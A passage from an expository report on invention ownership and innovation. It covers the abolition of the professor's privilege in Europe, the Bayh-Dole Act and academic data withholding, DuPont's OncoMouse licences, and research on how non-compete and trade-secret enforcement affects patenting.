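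Other academics may pass inventions to companies without involving the university's technology transfer office, which patents and licenses its research. Martínez and Sterzi (2019), in *University patenting and the quest for technology transfer policy models in Europe*, say this is relatively common in Europe and less so in the United States. The studies of Norway and Germany count a company's patent as an academic's if it names the professor, so these patents cannot explain the falls they found. But an invention disappears from the data if the company keeps it as a trade secret or leaves the professor's name off the patent.

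These hidden inventions could be a large part of the decline. A confidential survey asking researchers which ideas they had not reported would help estimate how large, although they have reasons not to admit to it. Patents were probably never the main way companies learned from academics. Martínez and Sterzi cite a 2002 study by Cohen and colleagues, which found that companies learned more from informal contact with academics than from licensing their patents. A reform could therefore halve patenting and barely change what companies learn, or it could damage informal contact even as universities' patent portfolios grow.

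Owning an invention also does not transfer what the scientist has not written down. Martínez and Sterzi report a 1996 survey of American universities in which 45% of licensed inventions were only a proof of concept and another 37% were only a laboratory prototype. A company that licenses such an invention usually needs the inventor's help, including what she remembers of failed experiments. That help is hard to specify in a contract, so the university can own the patent and still depend on the professor, much as Alcatel owned Brown's idea but could not get it to work.

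### More university patents, of lower quality

Universities in the reforming countries came to own many more patents, as the reforms intended, but the increase was often a transfer from other owners. Von Proff, Buenstorf and Hummel (2012), in *University Patenting in Germany before and after 2002*, found no overall rise in German academic patenting but a marked shift from patents owned by individuals and companies to patents owned by universities. The reform would therefore look successful if judged only by the number of university-owned patents.

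Martínez and Sterzi pooled data from European countries to study the quality of academic patents filed up to 2008, measuring importance by how often later patents cited them. They left out Finland because it changed its law much later than the others. In the countries that abolished the privilege, university-owned patents became less important and less valuable relative to those elsewhere, while academic patents owned by companies became more important.

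Sorting could produce both changes even if no invention got better or worse. Suppose universities own two patents with 8 and 4 citations, an average of 6, and companies own three academic patents with 5, 3 and 1, an average of 3. After the reform, companies no longer want the weakest of their three, and universities take it. The universities' average falls to 4.3 and the companies' average rises to 4. Martínez and Sterzi give a similar explanation in *Giving universities the rights to academics' inventions has backfired*, a commentary on their work, and add that many universities opened technology transfer offices with little experience.

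Hvide and Jones looked at Norwegian university researchers' patents as a group, not only those the universities owned, so the fall in quality they found can't be explained by how inventions were divided between owners. Together, the two studies suggest that fewer good inventions were patented and that universities ended up with the weaker ones.

### The case for university ownership

Supporters of the reform can fairly say that universities had little time to adapt. Few German universities had a professional technology transfer office in 2002, and the German data end in 2008 and the Finnish data in 2010. *University-owned Patents in West and East Germany* finds a clear break in the trend only at universities that had never patented before, which fits the idea that the reform helped beginners most. However, Czarnitzki and colleagues found that the number of professors who patented each year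 fell steadily from 1999 to 2008, so recruits who had never known the privilege were not making up for the decline by then.

The institute researchers who served as the German comparison group are perhaps the best reason to give the reform time. Their employers had always owned their inventions, yet even before the reform they averaged more patents than professors, both with company partners (1.01 a year against 0.88) and without (0.34 against 0.20). Researchers can evidently patent a lot under employer ownership if the employer knows how to handle patents. But the institutes do different work, and some of them, like Fraunhofer's, exist to do applied research for industry.

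Some German patent counts are more favourable to the reform. Schmoch (2007) found no evidence that the number of academics' patents had changed, and Dornbusch and colleagues (2012) found that academics' filings rose at the European Patent Office and fell at the German office. Applicants tend to use the European office for inventions they expect to be worth more, so universities may have become choosier. Martínez and Sterzi call both analyses descriptive, and neither had the kind of comparison group that makes Czarnitzki and colleagues' estimate more convincing. The fall in citation-weighted patents also does not suggest that universities chose well.

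University ownership has not removed every uncertainty for investors either. Kluwer Patent Blog (2018), discussing a Finnish proposal to allow more freedom of contract in the law on university inventions, described a foreign fund that considered investing in a Finnish biotechnology company. The company's chief technology officer was also a university professor and the head of a research institute, and he did much the same work in all three roles. Who owned each of his inventions depended on which job he was doing when he made it. A new statute cannot easily settle that question, but under the professor's privilege the investor would have had one fewer institution to consult.

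### Sweden and Italy

Sweden kept the privilege, so it is a natural place to look for the privilege's benefits. Åstebro and colleagues (2016), as Czarnitzki and colleagues summarise them, found that Swedish academics were twice as likely as American ones to start a company. In both countries, the founders earned less on average afterwards. Professors who own their ideas may therefore start more companies than is good for their own finances, though society could still benefit. But Sweden and the United States also differ in taxes, salaries and venture capital, so the gap may have little to do with who owns the inventions.

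A study of six North American universities by Kenney and Patton (2011) avoids some of these problems. Only the University of Waterloo in Canada let inventors keep their rights. It produced as many technology companies as the University of Wisconsin–Madison and more than the other four, with fewer staff and less research support. But because only Waterloo had this rule, its strength in engineering and its local culture could explain as much of the result as the rule does.

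In 2001 Italy gave professors the rights that its neighbours were taking away. Lissoni, Pezzoni and colleagues (2012), in *University autonomy, IP legislation and academic patenting*, studied 1996 to 2007 and concluded that the new privilege had "no impact at all" on academic patenting. If ownership by itself stimulated invention, patenting should have risen in Italy by about as much as it fell in Norway.

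The German results suggest why it did not. German professors with company partners had built those relationships over many years, and a change in the law could disrupt them quickly. Giving professors ownership does not provide them with partners, patent lawyers or money for fees. According to Science|Business' *Italy must live a little longer with professor's privilege*, most Italian academics did not want the work or cost of managing patents, and most of those with something to protect went to the technology transfer office anyway. Universities disliked the rule as well. Italy abolished it in 2023, after several delays, leaving Sweden as the only country in Europe that still has a professor's privilege.

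## The Bayh-Dole Act and secrecy in US universities

The European reforms copied the American Bayh-Dole Act, but the Act did not take ownership of inventions away from professors. Before 1980 the US government generally kept ownership of inventions it funded, including those by university scientists. The Act let universities keep them instead. Critics have therefore worried more that professors would become secretive than that they would stop inventing. A university that hopes to earn money from a discovery has a reason to delay publishing it and to restrict how other scientists use it.

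### What the Act changed

Before the Act, policies varied between federal agencies and over time, and universities often had to negotiate for rights case by case. The essay *Universities: The Fallen Angels of Bayh-Dole?* describes the Act as a default rule that replaced these policies. Congress at first limited it to small businesses and nonprofit organisations, including universities, because of long-standing objections to giving large companies monopolies on taxpayer-funded inventions. President Reagan extended the policy to large companies in 1983, and Congress wrote the extension into law the next year.

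A university gets ownership, which lawyers call title, in return for meeting a series of deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets them out in *Technology Transfer* (2026):

1. The inventor reports the invention to the university, which must tell the funding agency within two months.
2. The university decides, normally within two years, whether to keep title.
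3. If it keeps title, it typically applies for a patent within a year.
4. Once it has a patent, it must try to bring the invention to market and report on its efforts.

The government can take title to the invention if the university misses a deadline, and can always use it for its own purposes without paying. The university reports the invention to the agency, so the public learns of it only when a paper or patent document appears.

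Universities, companies and other recipients of federal money reported about 50,000 inventions from 2020 to 2024. They kept title to 56%, declined it for 21% and were still deciding on 18%. They gave low commercial potential as the reason for 72% of the inventions they declined.

The Act does not specify how a university gets an invention from the scientist, which was the main issue in Stanford's suit against Roche over the HIV test. Stanford argued that federal funding had automatically made it the owner, which would have left Mark Holodniy with nothing to sign over to Cetus. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. The Act lets a university "retain title", and the majority reasoned that a university can only retain title it already has. The usual rule therefore still applies to federally funded research, and the university needs an assignment like any other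 employer. Since 2018 federal rules have required universities to get one in writing from their research staff.

### University patents before and after 1980

University patenting rose from about 390 US patents a year in 1980 to more than 3,000 in 1999. But it had already been growing in the 1970s, and the trend shows no clear break when the Act took effect. Universities also had other reasons to patent more. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) points out that in 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered organisms, which opened much of biology to patenting. The Act applied to all American universities at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

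The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns for the Act, estimates that the annual number of patents on federally supported inventions has grown more than 70-fold since 1980 (Palmer 2026, *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*). Universities now own about 60% of these patents and the government 9%. This growth is measured from a low base, over 45 years in which research changed in many other ways.

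Supporters also note that companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held before 1980. This suggests the government was bad at finding users, but it may also have held many patents that nobody wanted. Recipients of federal research funding today decline ownership of about a fifth of their inventions, mostly because they see no market for them.

### How often scientists withhold results

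In the best-known survey of secrecy, Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) contacted 3,394 life scientists at the 50 universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and 2,167 (64%) replied. About a fifth of those who replied said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years.

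Some scientists said they delayed in order to apply for a patent, negotiate one or settle a dispute over who owned the invention. Others wanted to protect their lead over other scientists or to slow the spread of results that they or their sponsors disliked. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, a later review, reports that 28% of those who had delayed did so for this last reason, which is about one in 18 of all the scientists. It gives the example of Boots Pharmaceutical, which tried to stop researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, from publishing evidence that its thyroid drug Synthroid worked no better than generic versions. Boots was trying to protect sales, and a different rule on who owns university inventions would not have removed that motive.

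Scientists with commercial ties were more likely to delay publication. Blumenthal and colleagues estimated that the odds of delay were 1.34 times as high for those with research links to industry and 3.15 times as high for those who helped to commercialise university research. The differences are smaller in percentage terms. If 15% of scientists without such ties delayed publication, about 19% of those with industry links and 36% of those involved in commercialisation would have done so.

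Every university in the survey already worked under the Act, so the answers can't show whether university ownership caused the delays or whether scientists were more open before 1980. A government agency that wanted a patent might also have asked a scientist to wait while it filed.

Scientists can also withhold the data or materials behind a published paper when other scientists ask for them. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 universities with the most NIH money. A 2003 survey, *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, put similar questions to 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The table combines the results of the three surveys.

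| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Life scientists, 1997 study | Delayed publication by more than six months | 19.8% |
| Life scientists, 1997 study | Refused to share results | 8.9% |
| Geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials | Met at least one refusal | 47% |
| Geneticists | Refused at least one request | 12% |
| Trainees | Met at least one refusal over published work | 23.0% |
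| Trainees | Refused at least one request about their own published work | 7.9% |

The 47% figure counts every geneticist who was refused at least once, including someone who made ten requests and met one refusal, so the share of requests refused could be lower. The figure is also much higher than the share who admitted refusing anyone, perhaps because a few scientists with popular materials turn away many people, or because people remember other people's refusals better than their own. 28% of geneticists said that refusals had kept them from confirming published research.

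It is not clear that secrecy has been increasing. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reported that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld data. But these figures, published in 2006, seem to come from the same survey as Campbell's and to use a broader measure of withholding. Jerry Thursby and colleagues later surveyed 7,103 researchers in nine fields and found that most scientists in seven of the nine disclosed results before publication, according to Digital Scholarship's *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*. Because Thursby's team asked about sharing before publication, their results can't be compared with the earlier figures to show a trend.

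### Industry money and scientific rivalry

Industry funding has the clearest link to publication limits. *Delay and secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2011) used a 2008 survey that asked German researchers at universities and public institutes whether outside funding had led to a delay in publishing or to a partial or complete ban. The survey had 1,060 usable answers. Among researchers with industry sponsors, 41% reported a partial or complete ban, compared with 7% of those with other outside funding. These figures exclude researchers who reported only a delay.

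Researchers who mind secrecy less may be more willing to take company money, which would make the money's effect on secrecy look larger than it is. Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole therefore also modelled who gets outside funding. They estimated that when industry's share of a researcher's outside funding rises by ten percentage points, the chance of a publication delay or ban rises by 4.4 points, from about 25% for an average researcher. They did not know how competitive each researcher's field was.

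After Germany's 2002 reform, the law on who owns an invention was much the same for university and institute researchers, so it can't explain the difference between sponsors. The research contracts probably explain it, because a sponsor may negotiate who owns the results and when the scientists can publish them.

American sponsors ask for similar terms. The National Academies' expert review, *Influence of Technology Transfer on University Research Norms and Practices*, cites a 2007 survey of companies in which half tried to put delay clauses into 90% of their university contracts. The average delay was four months, too short to count in Blumenthal's survey. Most American and Canadian research universities now have written policies that limit delays, usually to under six months.

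The committee thought concern about delays had receded. An American scientist can publish first and apply for a US patent up to a year later, or quickly file a cheap provisional application to secure an early filing date. But most other countries have no such grace period, so publishing first is still risky for a university that hopes to sell a drug abroad.

Rivalry between scientists matters more when a colleague asks for data. The geneticists in Campbell's survey who refused requests did so mainly because of the effort involved or to protect future papers by themselves or their students, according to KevinMD (2011), a medical blog. They expressed little worry about commercial value, possibly because formal agreements already limited how recipients could use the data.

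Other surveys have also found that industry funding affects publication more than sharing. Blumenthal and colleagues linked research ties with industry to publication delays but did not list them among the factors associated with refusing to share. John Walsh and colleagues found no relationship between industry funding and whether biomedical researchers complied with requests. In Blumenthal's survey, however, scientists who commercialised research had 2.45 times the odds of refusing to share, and those in fields like the Human Genome Project, where many laboratories were racing to publish, had about twice the odds.

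There is much less evidence that patents themselves stop academic research. Walsh and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 biomedical scientists in 2004 and 2005 and found that few knew whether the materials and methods they used were patented, and none had abandoned a project because of a patent. Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured citations instead and found that papers received 10 to 20% fewer than expected after a patent on the same discovery came out. The committee warned that patents might have had little effect because scientists ignored them and owners rarely objected. That could change if owners began to enforce their patents against universities.

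### The OncoMouse

The chemical company DuPont did try to control how academics used its patents. In the 1980s scientists developed three ways of engineering mice to study disease. Mario Capecchi's group at the University of Utah invented "knock-out" mice, which lack a chosen gene. Philip Leder at Harvard University inserted genes that made mice prone to cancer. DuPont had paid for part of Leder's work and gained exclusive control of the patent. DuPont's own scientists developed Cre-lox, a tool that switches off a gene in a particular tissue.

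Utah never enforced its patent against researchers, who could buy knock-out mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds research mice, at roughly the cost of supplying them. DuPont required a licence for the other two types. Scientists had to report their progress every year, limit informal exchanges of mice with colleagues, and give DuPont a share of revenue from any commercial product that came out of the research. Few universities signed the licence.

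Some scientists shared the mice anyway. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory announced that the laboratory would distribute OncoMice without a licence. Scientists could get Cre-lox mice only informally, from colleagues who had made them and who often asked for co-authorship in return.

After years of complaints, NIH negotiated agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox in July 1998 and the OncoMouse in July 1999. The agreements did not change who owned the patents, but academics then needed only a one-page form, and DuPont gave up its claim on later products.

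Murray and colleagues used this change to measure the effect of access. Scientists normally describe a new mouse in a paper that later users cite, so citations show roughly how much research used each mouse. The researchers tracked citations to 2,171 such papers through 2006 and compared mice covered by the agreements with mice that had been freely available all along.

| Type of mouse | Patent | Access before the agreements | Papers | Estimated change in yearly citations |
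|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out | University of Utah | Open | 1,895 | Comparison group |
| Natural mutation | None | Open | 146 | Comparison group |
| OncoMouse | DuPont's control | Licence required, but mice available | 102 | +27% |
| Cre-lox | DuPont | Licence required, no public supplier | 28 | +47% |

Across both types of mouse covered by the agreements, citations rose by about 30%. The increase grew from 22% in the early years to 43% later, so it was not just a rush of papers that scientists had been holding back. Citations by senior authors who had not used a particular mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% increase among existing users was not statistically significant. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that a laboratory with a proven line of research will accept a costly licence, but one that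 wants to try an unlikely idea will not. If a licence costs a laboratory 8 in money and paperwork, and a successful project is worth 100, a project with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile, but one with a 5% chance is not.

The OncoMouse figure is the better test of licence terms because researchers could already get OncoMice from the Jackson Laboratory, so the agreement mainly removed the risk of a lawsuit. The Cre-lox agreement also created a reliable supplier, which may account for some of the larger increase. Both estimates could overstate the total gain for science if researchers switched from knock-out mice to DuPont's, or if some had already been using DuPont's mice in secret and began to cite them only when it was safe. Before the agreements, however, citations to DuPont's mice had followed much the same path as citations to knock-out mice.

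One might expect freer access to discourage scientists from creating new mice, since others could then profit from their work. In the version of the study that Murray and colleagues published in 2016, the agreements did not reduce the number of new mice. The 2009 version offers a possible explanation. In its model, the value of an early discovery is

*pA*(*pV* − *r* − *w*) − *w*,

where *p* is the chance that each of two stages of research succeeds, *V* is the value of the final result and *w* is the wage for each stage. *A* is the chance that a suitable person takes up the idea, and *r* is the extra gain that openness gives that person at the first researcher's expense. Let *p* be 0.5, *V* 100 and *w* 5. If access is closed, with *A* at 0.4 and *r* at 0, the early research is worth 4. If openness doubles *A* to 0.8 but raises *r* to 10, it is worth 9. If openness raises *A* only to 0.5,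 its value falls to 3.75. Openness can therefore encourage early research when the main difficulty is finding someone to continue it.

The mouse study shows that terms of access can matter a great deal even when ownership stays the same. Ownership was still relevant, because DuPont could impose its terms only by controlling the patents, and changing those terms took years of pressure and the personal involvement of NIH's director. University ownership did not guarantee openness. Utah did not enforce its patent, but DuPont gained control of Harvard's invention because it had helped pay for the research.

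### The case for the Act and the royalty proposal

Supporters of the Act argue that openness alone does not turn a discovery into a product. C4IP (2025), a group that campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, says companies take on the cost and risk of developing an early invention because a university licence lets them earn a return. Fossum (2026), in *How the Bayh-Dole Act Put a Camera in Your Phone*, credits the Act with helping to bring his invention, the image sensor in phone cameras, to billions of people. The argument is strong for a drug that needs years of trials, but weaker for a research tool, such as a lab mouse, that other scientists can use straight away.

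The economic totals that supporters cite do not establish the Act's effect. Palmer reports the Bayh-Dole Coalition's estimate that technology transfer from federally funded university and nonprofit research generated $3.3 trillion in economic output from 1996 to 2025. The estimate includes products that companies might have developed without the Act, and it relies on self-reported data.

Albert Link, John Scott and Robert Danziger argue the opposite in *Is the Bayh-Dole Act Stifling Biomedical Innovation?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018). They studied small companies with NIH grants and found that those with a university partner were less likely to bring their technology to market. They blame exclusive licences and disputes over how to share the profits. But companies may seek a university's help because a project is difficult, so the partnership may not have caused the failures.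 Link and colleagues also write that the Act requires universities to seek patents on potentially commercial discoveries, but universities can decline title and often do.

In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the government take half of what universities earn from patents on federally funded research. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he compared this to an investor's share in a business. Lutnick also threatened Harvard with the government's "march-in" rights under the Act, which allow it to force a patent owner to license others. No administration had ever used these rights. WisBusiness' *University research would likely decline if government took patent royalties* reports that nobody had introduced a formal plan for the royalty share as of October 2025. However, a Commerce Department agency had already said that it might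 require some new grant recipients to share revenue.

The think tank ITIF estimates that taking half of all university royalties would bring the federal government about $1.35 billion, less than half a day of Social Security spending, according to Insight Into Academia's *Patent Proposal Could Undermine University Innovation, Experts Warn*. ITIF contrasts this with the $33 billion in yearly federal tax revenue from university research parks, but a royalty share would put only some of that revenue at risk.

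A better objection is that most university licensing offices already lose money, as the Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Impacts of Proposed Patent Royalty Tax* (2025) points out. It adds that early drafts of the Act contained a similar payback clause, which Congress removed after federal agencies warned that it would hinder commercialisation. Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is the Government's Claim to University Patent Royalties a Better Deal*, are more sympathetic and suggest that a carefully designed government share of royalties might strengthen patent enforcement.

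The proposal would leave ownership with the universities and change only how the income is divided. Suppose a university gives its inventor a third of the income from a patent and spends 20 on patenting and finding a licensee. It then gains from patenting any invention likely to earn more than 30. If the government took half the income before the university and inventor split the rest, the university would keep only a third, and an invention would have to earn more than 60. Universities would stop patenting inventions likely to earn between 30 and 60, unless the government took a share only from the most successful ones. Scientists could still publish the unpatented inventions for anyone to use, so the public would lose mainly those that a company would develop only with exclusive rights.

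## Non-compete agreements and trade-secret law

An employer can own an invention and still lose much of its value when the inventor resigns. Nichia kept its blue LED patents after Shuji Nakamura left for California, but not his experience of growing the crystals. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, note that patents leave out knowledge such as unfinished research, research methods and experience of what did not work. American employers have two legal tools, non-compete agreements and trade-secret law, for keeping such knowledge from a competitor before anyone has misused it.

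Non-compete agreements are the more common tool. Reinmuth and Rockall cite a 2017 survey of companies in which 30 to 45% of private-sector workers had one. Nearly half of managers, engineers, scientists and similar staff in professional services reported having one. The true share may be higher, since many workers in a 2014 survey said they had learned of the clause only after starting the job.

Employers can also block a job move without a non-compete. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court may bar someone from a new job because she could not do it without using her old employer's trade secrets, even if she intends to keep them. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) describes the leading case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond*. William Redmond managed sports drinks at PepsiCo and knew its plans for pricing, distribution and marketing. In 1994 he accepted a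 job at Quaker, which sold the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He had no non-compete agreement, and he had promised Quaker not to reveal other companies' secrets. A federal court in Illinois still kept him out of the job until May 1995, and the appeals court agreed that he would need an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information" to do it fairly. In 1911, a New York court had been more sympathetic to employees, holding that judges could not make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory".

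### Gilson's argument about Silicon Valley

The usual defence of non-compete agreements and trade-secret law is that they protect companies from hold-up by employees, which makes research a safer investment. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued the opposite in 1999. He suggested that Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston, because California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, while Massachusetts enforces them. Engineers in California could move between companies or start their own, taking their knowledge with them.

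An invented example shows that both arguments can be right at once. Suppose the companies in a state have ten possible projects. A finished project is worth 100 to its company if the lead engineer stays. If she leaves, it is worth 40 to the company, and rivals gain 80 from her knowledge. She leaves half the time if she is free to, and one time in ten if she has an enforceable non-compete agreement.

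| | Engineers free to leave | Enforceable non-competes |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a project to the company | 70 | 94 |
| Average value to everyone | 110 | 102 |
| Projects that cost 60 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Projects that cost 80 | Dropped | Go ahead |
| Total gain if eight projects cost 60 and two cost 80 | 400 | 380 |
| Total gain if five cost 60 and five cost 80 | 250 | 320 |

In this example, companies always invest more under non-competes. Whether the state as a whole gains depends on how many projects would not have happened without non-competes. Comparing Silicon Valley with Route 128 cannot settle the question, because the two regions differed in much besides their contract law.

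### When states changed their rules

Michigan's legislature accidentally repealed the state's ban on non-competes in 1985, which gave researchers an early test of their effects. Nobody had lobbied for the change, so companies' plans or the state of the economy are unlikely to have caused it. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors in Michigan then changed employers less, especially those whose skills were most useful to their current company. Marx and colleagues later found that more inventors also left the state.

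Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used a much wider set of changes in state noncompete law. They scored each state every year on seven legal questions, such as whether a judge may rewrite an overly broad agreement to make it enforceable. In 2002, for example, a court applying Virginia law held that an employer had to offer an existing employee more than continued employment in return for her signature, and Virginia's score on that question fell from 8 to 3 out of 10. About 90% of the 73 changes from 1991 to 2014 came from court decisions, and a judge deciding one dispute is less likely than a legislature to be responding to trends in the state's industries.

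Johnson and colleagues compared 15 states, from four years before their first change to ten years after it, with 11 states that never changed their rules. An average-sized tightening cut citation-weighted patents by about 16% in the state as a whole and 18% within a typical field of technology, and the fall grew over the ten years. They left out California, Washington and Vermont because patenting there had followed unusual trends, but including them did not shrink the estimated fall. Ten of the 15 estimates for individual states were negative, and three of the other five were close to zero.

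Reinmuth and Rockall found a similar result with a slightly different sample. They first studied a March 2004 decision by Ohio's Supreme Court that suddenly made non-competes enforceable in more circumstances. Patenting in Ohio and inventors' moves between companies in the state then fell relative to a synthetic control. Across 26 changes in enforceability in different states, they estimate that an average tightening cut company patents by 13% and inventors' moves by 22%.

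Johnson and colleagues found a much smaller fall in moves, only 3.5%, and the difference may come from how they counted. A rule that reduces patenting also hides moves from the patent records. To measure this effect, they simulated inventors who changed jobs at a constant rate of 8% a year. The simulated records still showed about 7% fewer moves after the rules tightened. The real records showed a fall of about 11%, so roughly two-thirds of it came from the drop in patenting. Reinmuth and Rockall also relied on patent filings, so part of their 22% may have the same cause. Johnson and colleagues also used census data on all workers in innovative industries, which do not depend on patents, and got almost the same result as their corrected figure.

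### Fewer inventions or more secrets

A company that can stop its engineers from leaving has less need for patents, because its secrets are safer. The fall in patenting could therefore mean that companies kept more inventions secret rather than made fewer. One of Johnson and colleagues' own results seems to fit a shift to secrecy. After an average tightening, listed companies raised their research budgets by 10.4% but filed 27% fewer patents.

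Johnson and colleagues offer several reasons to doubt that secrecy explains most of the fall:

- Listed companies must discuss valuable trade secrets in their annual reports, and an average tightening raised the share that mentioned any by only about 1%, which was not statistically significant.
- Patents fell in drugs and medical devices, where rivals can copy products so easily that companies patent nearly everything, though this estimate was of borderline significance.
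- "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, fell by more than others.
- Technologies that inventors had mostly been developing in the affected states declined across the whole country, by 23% for an average tightening everywhere.

The evidence from annual reports is weaker than it looks. The sample included only companies that had mentioned trade secrets at some point, and these companies mentioned them in 87% of years. The measure also records only whether a company mentions trade secrets, so a company that doubled its number of secrets would still be counted the same way. The nationwide decline is more persuasive, because a company in an unaffected state has no new reason to prefer secrecy but does lose access to its neighbours' ideas. However, a company with laboratories in several states might change its patent policy in all of them,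 and Reinmuth and Rockall found almost no effect across state lines, so this evidence is also uncertain.

### Whether ideas spread less

If people carry knowledge between companies, non-competes should do the most harm to inventions that build on other companies' work. Johnson and colleagues report that patents citing at least one other US company fell twice as much as those citing none. Their ten-year estimates imply falls of about 12% and 4%, but this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), and the gap in the first five years was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). The direction fits Gilson's argument, but the result is too imprecise to confirm it.

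They also found that patenting fell most in the fields of technology where moves fell most. The two falls were roughly proportional, with a slope of 0.92. Taken literally, this means a 3.5% fall in moves would explain only about a 3% fall in patents, far short of 16%. Either each move matters more than this comparison of 19 fields suggests, or non-competes also reduce invention in other ways.

Stricter enforcement of non-competes may reduce patenting partly by discouraging new companies. Johnson and colleagues estimate that an average tightening reduced openings of new business sites in innovative industries by 3.1% and the jobs they created by 7.0%. Start-ups' patents fell by about twice as much as those of other companies. However, Reinmuth and Rockall, using a different census series, found no significant effect on applications to start a business and a fall in patents mainly at established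 companies.

### Weaker career incentives

Contigiani and colleagues suggest another way these rules could reduce invention. Inventors work partly to impress other employers, because an outside offer helps them get a raise or a better job. If a court might block the move, the offer is worth less, and inventors have less reason to make the extra effort. As in Anton and Yao's model, an inventor earns less from an idea when nobody else can bid for it.

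One study followed 353,889 inventors from 1976 to 2003 to test the effect of the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Courts in Illinois, New York, Washington, Utah and Iowa accepted the doctrine during the later part of that period, while others, including those in Massachusetts, Florida and Virginia, rejected it. Where courts accepted it, inventors' citation-weighted patents fell by 4 to 6% over the next two to four years. Rejecting it had no measurable effect, which makes sense because rejection left the existing rules in place. In a comparison of Illinois alone with seven other Midwestern states, the fall was about 7%.

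They also compared whole states and found a fall of about 25%, but this figure is unreliable. The same analysis showed a similar fall in states whose courts had rejected the doctrine, so the estimate probably reflects something else about the states.

Contigiani and colleagues split the patents into two groups to find out how much of the fall was a shift to secrecy. The first covered products such as drugs and chemicals, which may depend on a single patent, so companies have a strong reason to keep filing. The second covered products such as electronic devices, which may involve hundreds of patents, so companies can keep a few inventions secret without losing much protection. After courts accepted the doctrine, patents in the first group received about 5% fewer citations each, while those in the second showed no clear change. Since companies in the first group had little reason to switch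 to secrecy, the decline there probably reflects weaker inventions. Inventors' patents in that group also became useful in a wider range of fields. The researchers think inventors were trying to appeal to employers in other industries, where the doctrine would not block a move.

They found no sign that inventors combined ideas from different fields in less original ways, which one might expect if knowledge had stopped circulating. This conflicts with Johnson and colleagues' explanation, though neither team could test its explanation directly. The two rules may also work differently. A non-compete discourages moves that the employee knows in advance she cannot make, whereas under inevitable disclosure she learns whether she can move only if her employer sues.

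### Why firms outside California patented more

The clearest evidence that companies switch between patents and secrecy comes from a 1998 ruling that made it easier for employees to leave. In *Application Group v. Hunter Group*, a California appeals court refused to enforce non-compete agreements from other states. Before then, an engineer who had signed one in Ohio, for example, risked having a California court enforce it. After the ruling, California companies could hire people whose employers had thought they could keep them.

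Kang and Lee (2020), in *How innovating firms manage knowledge leakage*, studied the companies that lost this protection, all of them outside California. They compared patent filings from 1994 to 2002 by companies in states that strongly enforced non-competes with filings by companies in states that did not. After the ruling, the first group filed about 3.7% more patents, or one extra patent every four years for an average company. Companies in that group with 50 to 99 inventors filed 21% more. The increase came mainly from companies that had trade secrets, and they did not spend more on research.

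So when staff became harder to keep, companies moved from secrecy towards patents. They accepted public disclosure in exchange for legal protection, as Kang and Lee (2022) put it. The reverse should also hold, and some of the fall in patents after states tightened their rules was probably a move towards secrecy, though it is hard to say how much. The California ruling's 3.7% effect is small next to 16%, but the ruling mattered only to employees willing to move there, and a change affecting every local competitor could do more.

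The pattern may not hold for outright bans. *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a study of state bans on non-competes, found that companies seemed to rely more on trade secrets after the bans, even though workers moved more. This weakens any simple rule that more mobility means less secrecy, although companies can combine patents and secrecy, for example by patenting a product and keeping secret how they make it. The study also found that trade-secret lawsuits became rarer in the long run, contrary to the common fear that employers would replace non-competes with lawsuits over secrets.

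### The case for enforcement

Defenders of non-competes can point to some evidence that companies invest more when they can keep their staff, but studies disagree. Johnson and colleagues found higher research spending, while Jeffers (2023) found higher spending on buildings and equipment but not on research. Garmaise (2011), who studied a handful of changes in state law, found that stricter enforcement reduced capital spending per employee. If research spending is a better guide than patents to what companies invent, non-competes may look much better than the patent figures suggest.

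Non-competes may also affect which projects companies choose. Conti (2014) studied legal changes in Texas and Florida and found that companies took on riskier research when non-competes became easier to enforce, perhaps because an employee who achieved a rare success was less likely to take it to another company. Xiao (2022) found nearly the opposite in medical devices, where companies did more work that built on existing knowledge and less that departed from it. Conti used only two legal changes and Xiao only one industry, so their results may not apply elsewhere.

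Another defence is that patents are a poor measure of inventions kept secret. The tests described above make a large increase in secret inventions unlikely, but they cannot rule it out. Even if there were such an increase, the public would learn less from these inventions than from patented ones. *Proprietary Knowledge Protection and Product Market Performance* cites several studies in which companies that invested more in proprietary knowledge disclosed less.

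### Comparison with ownership rules

The table lists these estimates alongside some of the earlier ones for ownership rules. It separates comparisons of whole states from studies that follow individuals, because the state comparisons usually give larger figures. State comparisons include people who never became inventors or who left the state, but they also pick up more unrelated differences between states.

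| Change in the rules | What researchers compared | Change in patents | Change in job moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter non-competes (Johnson and colleagues) | States | −16%, citation-weighted | −3.5% |
| Stricter non-competes (Reinmuth and Rockall) | States | −13% | −22% |
| Laws protecting spare-time inventions | States | +14% | Not measured |
| *Alcatel v. Brown*, IT patents | States | −24% | Not measured |
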